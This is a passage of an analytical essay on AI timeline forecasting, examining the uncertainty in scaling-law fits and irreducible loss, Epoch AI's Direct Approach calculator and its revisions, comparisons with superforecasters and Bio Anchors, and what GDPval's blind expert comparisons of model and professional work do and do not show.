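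Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how well such data determine the curve over a much shorter extrapolation. They took four collections of training runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, and fitted the same five-parameter law to each by the usual method. They then searched for other parameter values that fitted the runs at least as well and compared the predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the collection, the most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

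Some of this spread arises because the usual method doesn't find the best fit. Its error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But a better search may not remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum that still differed 75-fold in compute. If equally good fits disagree by one or two orders of magnitude at 300 times the data, they could disagree by many more at several million times the data. Each row in the table above therefore reflects only one of many curves that the runs allow.

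The form of the law is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer formula on several collections of runs. When both were fitted to one limited selection of runs, the older law's error on the most distant predictions was about six times the newer formula's, but the errors were nearly equal with the full collection. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training set-up, evaluation and curve fitting may lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

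*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis and concluded that Chinchilla's practical guidance on dividing compute between model size and data remains sound. That guidance can hold even if the law is badly wrong about the loss of a model a million times larger than GPT-4, because it depends on the ratio of the law's two reducible terms, whereas the Direct Approach depends on their absolute size. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere noted that the law has many adjustable parameters, but expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling continues as it has. He was content with a forecast explicitly conditional on scaling continuing that way.

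### What the irreducible loss means

The irreducible loss is much lower than people's loss when they predict text, and models became better than people at this task years ago. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, compared people and models in two experiments on web text. One measured how often the first guess was right, and the other estimated perplexity. In both, people did worse than relatively small models such as GPT-2-large and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

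A reader of Barnett's post asked why the loss should be evidence of anything about human-level reasoning. Barnett replied that his approach has "almost nothing to do with human-level abilities to predict tokens". It compares the model's writing with what people write, not with their predictions of the next token. GPT-2 had a divergence of about 0.5 nats by Liu's formula, so an ideal judge would recognise its writing after about four tokens, even though it could beat people at predicting the next token.

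The same reader raised a stronger objection, that the constant E needn't be the entropy of human text. It is the loss that one type of model, trained in one way on one collection of text, would approach if it grew without limit. Another type of model could approach a lower loss. Barnett agreed, but argued that E should equal the entropy if the models can represent a wide enough range of patterns, since one can define the entropy of a language as the limit of ever better approximations to it. He also conceded that the two might differ because these models can look back over only a limited stretch of text, so they miss any pattern that depends on something earlier.

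The bound requires E to be almost exactly the entropy of human text, because the target divergence is so small. With a slowdown of 53, a model must have a divergence of at most 0.017 nats per token, or 1% of E, to write convincing papers. Suppose that 0.02 of the 1.69 nats came from a limitation of the models and the rest from the randomness of human writing. Then the divergence could never fall below 0.02, and k could never exceed about 4,700 tokens, however much compute a developer used. The calculation would still give 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, even though this type of model could never write convincing papers.

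Nobody knows E that precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues give their estimate a standard error of 0.03, nearly twice the allowed divergence. The three estimates of 1.69, 1.82 and 1.89 differ by more than GPT-4's estimated divergence. Sempere called E a "dangling parameter" because the only way to estimate it is to fit it together with the other parameters. So a developer who trained a model of the required size couldn't tell from its loss whether it had reached the target.

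Liu tried to check E against independent estimates of the entropy of English. E is 1.69 nats per token, or 0.54 bits per character at about 4.5 characters per token. Shannon's guessing experiments gave 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, an extrapolation from text compression gave 0.7 ± 0.2, and the best program on a standard compression test reaches 0.86. Most of the estimates are around 0.8, so the scaling law's estimate is the outlier.

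That doesn't show that E is too low, because most of the other figures are upper limits that a better compressor or guesser would lower, and they come from different texts. By the published law, GPT-4's total loss is about 1.83 nats per token, or 0.59 bits per character on Liu's conversion. No predictor can average less than the entropy of its text, so if the law is roughly right about GPT-4, the entropy of that text can't be 0.8. Liu suspects that much depends on how well the tokens suit the text. A discrepancy of 0.26 bits per character is about 0.8 nats per token, almost 50 times the allowed divergence, so these comparisons are much too coarse to confirm the value of E.

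The entropy also depends on what information the predictor has. Another reader wondered whether some of the irreducible loss might become reducible once a model could observe the world. A chemist who has just weighed a sample knows what number she will write, but a model given only the preceding text can't determine it. A judge who sees only the text can't determine it either, and would accept any plausible number. The relevant entropy for the judge is therefore the higher one, calculated from the text alone. The compute calculation still holds, but a model's loss could fall to that entropy without the model ever getting a measurement right.

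### Web text and scientific text

Epoch acknowledges that the law comes from internet text but, according to Convergence Analysis, argues that there is no reason to think it wouldn't also hold for scientific text. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that laws of the same form also fit images, video and other kinds of data. This is good evidence that scientific text follows some power law, but it doesn't show that the constants are the same, and the compute estimate depends almost entirely on them.

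Recent theoretical work suggests that they aren't. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the exponent of the data term by two properties of the text itself. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of the text before it. If the remaining uncertainty after n tokens falls towards its floor in proportion to 1/n^u, then u measures this. The other is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with the distance between them, in proportion to 1/n^c. Their argument runs as follows:

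1. A model can learn from a connection only if it stands out from the random noise in the training data, and with T tokens that noise is about 1/√T.
2. A connection over distance n therefore becomes detectable when 1/n^c is larger than 1/√T. The longest useful distance is T^(1/2c).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains there, which is proportional to 1/T^(u/2c).

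They measured u and c in two collections of text, then trained small models to see whether the losses followed the prediction. For TinyStories, simple children's stories written by language models, u was 0.34 and c was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.19. For Wikipedia articles, u was 0.27 and c was 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.14. The measured losses agreed well with both predictions, with little difference between the types of model they tested.

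So the exponent seems to depend on the text, and it is smaller for text that is harder to predict. If this carries over to scientific papers, which are surely less predictable than children's stories, Hoffmann's exponent could be wrong for them. For example, multiplying k by ten takes 3 million times as much compute with the published β of 0.28, 160 million times as much with 0.19, and 12 billion times as much with 0.14.

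These are not estimates for scientific text, for which Cagnetta and colleagues report no measurements. Their experiments also cover only connections across a few dozen tokens, and they say it is an open question whether the theory applies to the largest models, which process more than 100,000 tokens at once. But anyone with a large collection of papers could use their method to measure u and c and get a rough exponent for science, with far less compute than it takes to train hundreds of models.

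### Whether there is enough text

The compute figures assume that a developer can always find more fresh text. At a slowdown of 53, a model would need 8 × 10¹³ parameters and 4 × 10¹⁶ training tokens under the published law, or 5 × 10¹³ parameters and about 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens under the replication. The replication's token count is over 400 times the number Chinchilla was trained on.

A larger model can make up for only part of a shortage of text. Even with an infinitely large model, which would eliminate the law's model-size term, the data term would still have to fall to 0.017 nats. That would take about 9 × 10¹³ tokens according to the replication and 5 × 10¹⁵ according to the published law.

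The 120 million papers in Fire and Guestrin's analysis, at 5,600 tokens each, total about 7 × 10¹¹ tokens. The replication implies that an infinitely large model that read all of them once would still have a divergence of about 0.1 nats and would pass a judge with a slowdown of 53 for only about 950 tokens, roughly the first page and a half of a paper. Developers can add text from elsewhere, repeat the papers or generate new ones with a model, but the law was fitted to fresh text from the web, so it can't be used to estimate how much any of these would help a model write scientific papers.

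## From compute to a date

To turn a requirement in FLOP into a year, a forecaster has to predict how much compute the largest training runs will use. Epoch AI released its calculator for this in May 2023 and later revised it several times. For each year, it multiplies three quantities: the dollars a developer will spend on the largest run, the FLOP a dollar buys, and the factor by which better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result. The product is effective compute, which is how much compute 2023 algorithms would have needed to do equally well. Epoch dates transformative AI to the first year when effective compute exceeds the requirement.

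Since every input is uncertain, the program draws each one from a probability distribution, works through the years, and repeats this many times. The chance of transformative AI by 2030 is the share of runs in which compute passes the requirement by then.

### What goes into the calculator

Spending starts at $61 million in 2023, based on a tentative guess at the cost of GPT-4. It then roughly triples each year, with an 80% range of 146% to 246% annual growth. That pace can't last, so spending levels off as it approaches a fixed share of world output, between 0.0137% and 1.46%. With world output at $117 trillion, the ceiling is between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion, with a middle value of about $165 billion.

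A dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023. Epoch assumes a chip that costs $5,000 and stays in use for about three years if hardware improves by 30% a year, or 12 years if it stops improving. To the general trend in chips it adds gains from specialising them for AI, typically about 26% a year, up to a total of 250-fold. (The printed formula takes the larger of two numbers where it should take the smaller, and would grant the whole 250-fold gain in the first year.)

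Epoch bases its estimate of algorithmic progress on computer vision, where the compute needed for a given result fell by about 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, each year. It multiplies the 0.4 by a factor, taken from a staff poll, for how fast potentially transformative models would improve by comparison. The factor's median in the published specification is 0.66, which reduces the yearly gain to about 1.8-fold. Epoch used another poll to cap the total gain, typically at about five orders of magnitude.

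With every input at its middle value, and chips improving by 30% a year, the path looks roughly like this.

| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from algorithms | Effective FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $61 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | $1.6 billion | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | $90 billion | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10³⁰ | 70 | 8 × 10³¹ |
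| 2035 | $210 billion | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 1,500 | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 2040 | $230 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10³² | 30,000 | 1 × 10³⁷ |

Effective compute grows almost ninefold a year at first, then a little over threefold a year once spending nears its ceiling around 2030. Raising the compute requirement tenfold therefore delays the date by about one year if it falls before 2030, and by about two years if it falls later. In runs where the ceilings are low, the delay is much longer.

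The starting values and the basic trends in spending, chips and vision algorithms come from measurements. The ceilings, the gains from specialisation and the vision multiplier are guesses, mostly by Epoch's staff. The ceilings have little effect on early dates but largely determine the later half of the distribution.

### Two corrections to the requirement

Epoch makes two changes to the requirement before comparing it with effective compute. The first corrects for the probability that the distributions for text length and slowdown factor put on requirements developers had already passed. The largest training runs by 2023 used about 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody had built transformative AI with them.

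Epoch treats the arrival of transformative AI as a chance event that becomes more likely as compute grows. If the compute requirement is T and the largest training run uses C, the expected number of arrivals per year is (C/T)^0.3, which equals one when C = T. Epoch then counts eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵, all without an arrival, and weights each possible T by the probability of seeing no arrival in those years if that T were correct. The last column below extends the calculation by one more year each at 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ effective FLOP, which is roughly the history since then.

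| Requirement (FLOP) | Weight kept in 2023 | Weight kept with three more years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 5% | Almost none |
| 10²⁵ | 22% | Almost none |
| 10²⁷ | 68% | 2% |
| 10²⁹ | 91% | 38% |
| 10³² | 99% | 88% |

The correction is sound in principle, and anyone using the calculator today should repeat it with the larger runs. But the exponent of 0.3 is arbitrary. Epoch chose it to smooth the result, and a larger one would rule out low requirements more sharply.

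The second correction turns the upper bound into an estimate. Epoch shrinks the distance between the requirement and 10²⁵ to five sevenths of its size, counted in orders of magnitude:

log₁₀(new T) = 25 + (5/7) × (log₁₀(old T) − 25)

The formula lowers a requirement of 10³² to 10³⁰, and one of 10³⁵ to about 10³². Lowering the requirement is reasonable because it is an upper bound, though Epoch doubts that it is more than a few orders of magnitude too high if autoregressive models remain dominant. But Epoch's reasoning doesn't lead to five sevenths in particular. The formula also raises any requirement below 10²⁵, which can't be justified on the grounds that the requirement is an upper bound.

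Epoch's median text length and slowdown factor imply a requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP under the published scaling law. On the middle path above, effective compute passes that requirement in 2036. The rescaling, which relies on a fraction that Epoch never derived, moves the date five years earlier, to 2031.

### How the forecast moved

Three sets of default results have appeared.

| Version | Median year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
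| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 2036 | – | 70% | 80% |
| Version that Convergence Analysis tested | 2033 | – | – | 79% |
| Epoch's latest | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |

In July 2023 Epoch replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress (0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year) with an estimate from computer vision (initially 0.21 to 0.65), which made the forecast later. It also changed how it treated the requirement to reflect that the framework gives an upper bound, which made the forecast earlier. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few runs.

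The biggest change came in October, when Epoch raised spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. At the old middle rate of about 63%, spending takes 16 years to climb from $61 million to $165 billion. At the new rate it takes seven. Epoch also raised algorithmic progress slightly, to between 0.244 and 0.775 orders of magnitude a year. (The 2033 median appeared in May 2024 but probably comes from a version before October.)

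Epoch explained that it used to follow the trend for the very largest runs but now thought the trend for all significant runs was more reliable. That is a strange choice for a calculator about the largest run. The same page gives historical growth for large runs as 25.9% to 151.3% a year, so nearly all of the new range lies above the historical range.

### How far the date moves when the guesses change

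In *Now this is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis varied the two quantities that Epoch polled its staff about. The third column below gives an estimate of how far each change moves the middle requirement, based on the published scaling law and the five-sevenths rescaling.

| Change | New median year | Rise in requirement (orders of magnitude) | Delay per order of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
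| Default | 2033 | – | – |
| Slowdown factor between 5 and 100 | 2039 | 1.8 | 3 years |
| Required text ten times as long | 2057 | 4.6 | 5 years |
| Slowdown factor between 2 and 5 | 2076 | 5.7 | 8 years |

The default 80% range for the slowdown factor was 6.6 to 433, so the first test only removes the slowest judges. Each order of magnitude adds a longer delay further down the table because spending and algorithms reach their ceilings in more runs.

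Changes in the other direction had much less effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the first correction gives little weight to requirements that developers had already passed. Assuming that human judges are slow therefore makes the date only a few years earlier, while assuming they are quick can make it 40 years later.

Convergence Analysis also ran Epoch's Python notebook, which implements the method under somewhat different assumptions. With the original scaling law, the notebook gave a median date of 2054 and a median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP. With the corrected law, these fell to 2044 and 10³⁴, and the chance of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The median dates from Epoch's calculator and notebook therefore differed by 21 years with their original inputs. Epoch had said it intended to add the corrected law to the calculator,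 but the calculator's changelog ends in March 2024, a month before the correction came out.

### Two hundred years of world output

Liu uses the same scaling law and concludes that the first human-level AI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. He estimates that a 4,000-word paper, at a slowdown factor of 10, takes about 2 billion times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, a model that large would cost $2 × 10¹⁶, about 200 years of world output. If the world spent half its output on the model and the economy grew by 2% a year, the model would be finished in 2133.

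The estimate depends heavily on the slowdown factor. Using Epoch's median of 53 instead of 10 cuts the compute by a factor of about 50,000 and brings the cost to $400 billion.

Even with Liu's slowdown factor, the date depends on his assumption that chips and algorithms never improve. The same requirement is met in 2133 under that assumption, but in 2035 on the middle path of Epoch's calculator, when effective compute reaches 2 billion times its 2023 level. By then, spending on the largest run has risen about 3,400-fold, FLOP per dollar 370-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1,500-fold, which multiply to 1.9 billion.

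Liu argues that a successful system will need more than further scaling, perhaps better data, a better architecture or training on more than text. Epoch would count much of that as algorithmic progress. On this reading, Liu's estimate shows what scaling would cost with 2023 technology, but is little help in predicting when anyone could afford a successful system.

### Forecasters who rejected the output

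In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. Some of the questions matched inputs to Epoch's calculator, and Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, put the forecasters' answers into the calculator's May 2023 version. She did not change Epoch's compute requirement.

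| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Current spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in spending a year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median year from the calculator | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the calculator | 76% | 53% | 65% |
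| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth accounted for most of the difference between Epoch's output and the forecasters', closely followed by algorithmic progress. Some forecasters thought training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Others expected tighter budgets at the big technology companies, or a shortage of text to train on. One team took the lack of submissions to a public efficiency leaderboard as a sign that few people cared about the problem. They stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and didn't have some of the research Epoch later used.

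The last two rows are harder to explain. Even with the superforecasters' own cautious inputs, the calculator produced a probability 14 times higher than the one they had stated. Part of the gap arises because the direct question was about a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, whereas the calculator only checks whether effective compute has passed a threshold. If the superforecasters had accepted a 53% chance of passing the threshold, their direct answer would imply only a 7% chance that such growth would follow. For the experts, the implied chance would be 25%.

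Someone who doubts the threshold can hold both views consistently. The forecasters never endorsed Epoch's requirement, and they may well have thought that a model able to write convincing papers would still be far from transforming the economy. The comparison makes their beliefs about inputs look poor in hindsight, but it hardly tests their doubts about the Direct Approach.

### What Bio Anchors got wrong

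Cotra's Bio Anchors works like Epoch's calculator but gets the compute requirement from a different source. Cotra averaged several guesses about the compute a human-level system would need. Some were based on the computing power of the brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the system would have to plan. One added up the calculations in all animal brains throughout evolution. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts this last figure at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 22 orders of magnitude above the compute for GPT-3.

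In a review of timeline models, Epoch AI lists Cotra's results as an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Alexander thinks this median is now implausibly late, but he finds that the strange anchors distorted the forecast little because the extreme guesses roughly cancelled out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

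The error was mainly in the growth rate. Alexander relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions with Epoch's data. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of her model, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, with compute rising 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Their forecasts for spending and the price of compute were fairly close, but they had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year instead of 200%. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

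Cotra based her estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match an older program halved about every 16 months. She then lowered the rate, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad task. She said she had studied this input less than any other. Later work found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found.

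Epoch's calculator repeats the mistake on a smaller scale. It too takes its rate from computer vision and then lowers it, from 2.5-fold to about 1.8-fold a year, while Crox's figures give a threefold rate. But it improves on Bio Anchors by drawing its main inputs from distributions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised Cotra for using single values for some of them, which made her forecast too confident.

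The Direct Approach also has a better starting point for estimating the requirement. Cotra estimated how much less efficient algorithms were than the brain partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, and solar panels with leaves. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph pointed out, in a comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. A language model's loss at least depends on how good current algorithms are. But the slowdown factor came from a poll, and changing it can move the requirement as much as switching biological anchors.

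### Events since 2023

Crox's figures are close to other measurements. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. The calculator's middle path has compute growing almost fivefold, which is too high, and algorithms improving 1.8-fold, which is too low. These errors partly cancel, so the path's overall rate of nearly ninefold is not far below the observed 10.7. With the spending growth Epoch assumed in May 2023, the rate would have been about fivefold, so the October revision brought the calculator closer to the observed rate, even though the argument for the revision was weak.

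If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, it reaches about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2026. The next table shows when it would reach various requirements from there, without the five-sevenths rescaling. The last column gives the dates if compute stops growing in late 2026 and only algorithms continue to improve, at threefold a year.

| Requirement | Effective FLOP | At 10.7-fold a year | At threefold a year |
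| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average paper, slowdown 53, corrected law | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2027 | 2027 |
| Average paper, slowdown 53, published law | 2 × 10³¹ | 2029 | 2031 |
| Liu's 4,000-word paper, slowdown 10 | 4 × 10³⁴ | 2032 | 2038 |
| Epoch's median length, slowdown 53, published law | 10³⁵ | 2032 | 2039 |

These requirements differ by a factor of 500,000, yet at the recent pace of growth all the dates fall within about six years of each other. If growth slows, the same differences in the requirement spread the dates further apart, as happens in the calculator once spending reaches its ceiling.

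The first row is somewhat suspect. At 8 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP and a slowdown of 53, the published law gives a k-performance of about 2,500 tokens, and the corrected law gives about 4,800, which is nearly the length of an average paper. The corrected figure would mean that a pure imitator trained with today's resources could write almost a whole paper before a typical judge recognised it.

Experienced readers are better than that typical judge at telling AI text from human text. By the earlier estimate, they needed 230 to 450 tokens of GPT-4o's text. Since 4,000 times the effective compute multiplies k only by 3.6 to 4.4, they would now need about 800 to 2,000 tokens, or one to three pages. Nobody can check this prediction on commercial chatbots, because post-training adds habits to their writing that the scaling law doesn't account for.

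The estimate also depends on what counts as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because better data also reduces the compute needed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models' training compute with their scores on capability tests. It finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study, covering 2012 to 2023, found a threefold fall each year.

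At those rates, effective compute would already be between about 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³³ FLOP, more than the average paper requires under either law. But the higher rates include post-training, which can raise a model's test scores without making its writing closer to a person's. The threefold rate is better for estimating k because that study looked at the text-prediction stage. Post-training gains do matter for estimating when AI will automate a job, but the calculator doesn't account for them separately.

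Barnett never treated the calculator's output as his own forecast. In the discussion of his 2023 essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, he lowered the original distribution because it was an upper bound. He then estimated the requirement at about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. At the recent pace of growth, effective compute would reach 10³² FLOP in 2029.

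Barnett gave this figure in reply to a critic who thought Epoch's distribution, which peaks near 10³⁵ FLOP, was too high. The critic thought developers would probably switch from imitation to something more efficient, and suggested about four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, or 10²⁹ FLOP. Effective compute has now nearly reached that level without transformative AI, which counts somewhat against the critic's guess but not against Barnett's.

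Barnett expected transformative AI within about 15 years without war, regulation or other disruption. His median estimate was 20 to 30 years after allowing for such delays and for the chance that the model was wrong. He later became more optimistic about hardware and thought a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP was possible before 2026. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have reached only about 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

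Neither Barnett nor Besiroglu appears to have published an assessment of the calculator since. In Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* (February 2025), Barnett predicted that economically valuable abilities would lag behind reasoning, and that agents able to operate a computer reliably would arrive significantly later than good reasoning models. If he is right, effective compute could pass the requirement well before the economy changes.

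## Blind expert judgements of AI work

Epoch's dates depend on how much text an expert would need to identify a model, which nobody has measured for expert work. A more direct test is to give an expert two finished pieces of work, one by a professional and one by a model, and ask which is better. OpenAI has done this for dozens of occupations with a benchmark called GDPval. OpenAI reports that the best models now match or beat the professionals most of the time.

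### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, wanted to measure what models can do before the effects appear in employment or growth figures, since an invention can take decades to spread through an economy. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, government, health care and finance.
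2. In each sector they picked the occupations with the largest total wages whose work is mainly digital, usually five. GPT-4o sorted the tasks in the US Department of Labor's occupational database into manual and digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.
3. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in one of these occupations. The average was 14 years, and about one applicant in ten got through.
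4. These experts turned work from their own careers into 1,320 tasks. Each has a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck. At least three people reviewed every task.
5. For 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, other experts in the same occupation saw the request, the files and unlabelled deliverables from models and humans. They ranked the deliverables and could declare a tie.

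Half of these 220 tasks would take a professional five hours or more, and the longest would take 100 hours. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human version, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

These graders resemble the judge Barnett and Besiroglu had in mind much more than the players in a five-minute Turing test do, because they know the occupation and can check the work against the original files. But they judge which deliverable is better, not which one a machine produced.

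### What the graders preferred

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the human expert's. (Patwardhan and colleagues first called this "just over half" and later corrected it to just under half.) The rates in 2026 are far higher.

| Model | Wins or ties against human experts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% |
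| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The last four figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, whose results table combines wins and ties and doesn't name the graders. OpenAI built the benchmark and sells the model at the top of the table, so an independent replication with human graders would be valuable. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, contain no GDPval score.

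The graders' reasons in the first round show what affects a win rate. They most often rejected a model's work because it hadn't followed the instructions fully. Factual errors appeared in only 2% to 3% of all samples, and broken formatting in 3% to 8%. Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points when Patwardhan and colleagues made some changes to its tools and gave it new instructions, including one to inspect its files as images before submitting them. Making it reason longer raised its win rate by at most 6.1 points. Better presentation therefore helped nearly as much as longer reasoning, although some of the formatting faults were serious enough to make a document hard to use.

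The graders often disagreed, and the average agreement between them was 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues score a vote for the model as 1, a vote for the human as 0 and a tie as one half, and define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores.

Some of that agreement is expected by chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each voted for it at random 12.5% of the time would still agree in 78% of cases. For a model that wins half the time, two such graders would agree in only 50%. Agreement was indeed highest for the weakest models, so the graders are least reliable near parity, where forecasters most need them. When another set of experts reviewed comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work to be the better one about 23% of the time.

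### Why winning half the time does not show indistinguishability

If a model's work were indistinguishable from an expert's, swapping the two would make no difference to the grader. Whatever the grader's taste, the model would therefore win as often as it lost in the long run, so its wins plus half its ties would equal 50% of comparisons.

The more common measure, wins or ties, has a different value at that point because it gives the model all the ties.

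| Share of ties | Wins for an indistinguishable model | Wins or ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 55% |
| 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 30% | 70% |

A model that wins or ties 50% of comparisons is still somewhat behind the experts if there are any ties, because it loses more often than it wins. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time, which makes it look closer to parity than it was.

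A 50% win rate against human experts doesn't mean that a model's work is indistinguishable from theirs. A grader may recognise the model's report every time and like it as much as the human's, so that each wins half the comparisons. The model would also win half if it did superb work on half the tasks and useless work on the rest, or if graders couldn't judge the work and picked at random.

GDPval's graders could probably recognise some of the models. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders' opinions of AI writing could therefore have raised or lowered their ratings of such work.

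A win rate far from 50% shows that the work is distinguishable, as GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test did. If GPT-5.5's 84.9% included no ties, someone who always guessed that the preferred deliverable was the model's would be right 84.9% of the time. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and they guessed at random on those, they would be right about 75% of the time. An indistinguishable model would score 84.9% only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties.

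Graders can tell the model's deliverables from the human experts' because they judge the model's to be better. Feigenbaum foresaw this when he noted that a machine much better than the best people would fail his test. A model can improve from losing most comparisons to winning most of them without ever resembling a human expert.

The win rate is therefore more useful for forecasting when AI will automate work, since employers want good work and mostly don't mind whether it looks human. But it can't be used in place of k-performance, because a preference between two deliverables leaves out most of the evidence about who produced them. It also doesn't support Barnett and Besiroglu's argument that a hidden defect would reveal that a model did the work, because a grader can prefer the report with the defect.

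### What a win is worth

OpenAI also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. In the simplest procedure, the model does the task, the expert reviews the result, and if it isn't good enough the expert does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would need alone and w is the model's win rate, which Patwardhan and colleagues define here as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human's. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. The table gives the resulting speed relative to an unaided expert. In the last column, the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough.

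| Model | Win rate | Model alone | One attempt, then the expert | Repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but giving it one attempt at each task made them only 12% faster and cut costs by about 15%. GPT-4o slowed them down. By the formula, a single attempt saves time once the win rate exceeds about 28%, well below parity. At a win rate of 84.9%, with the same review time and a model as fast as GPT-5, the expert would work 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because someone still has to check the work.

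The formula underrates models by treating every loss as worthless, when many of GPT-5's losing deliverables were good enough to use. Other experts who rated those losses most often called them "acceptable but subpar", and considered about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 lost or tied 61% of its comparisons by the paper's definition, so at most about 18% of all its work was unfit for use.

It is too lenient in another way. About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is up to 1.8% of all its deliverables, or one in 55. The average task was worth about $400. Even if using the model saved that whole amount each time, catastrophes at that rate would cancel the savings if they cost more than about $22,000 each, unless the reviewer caught them. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes.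 The ratings cover only GPT-5's losses, so they don't show how often the human experts' work was catastrophic.

### When models are the judges

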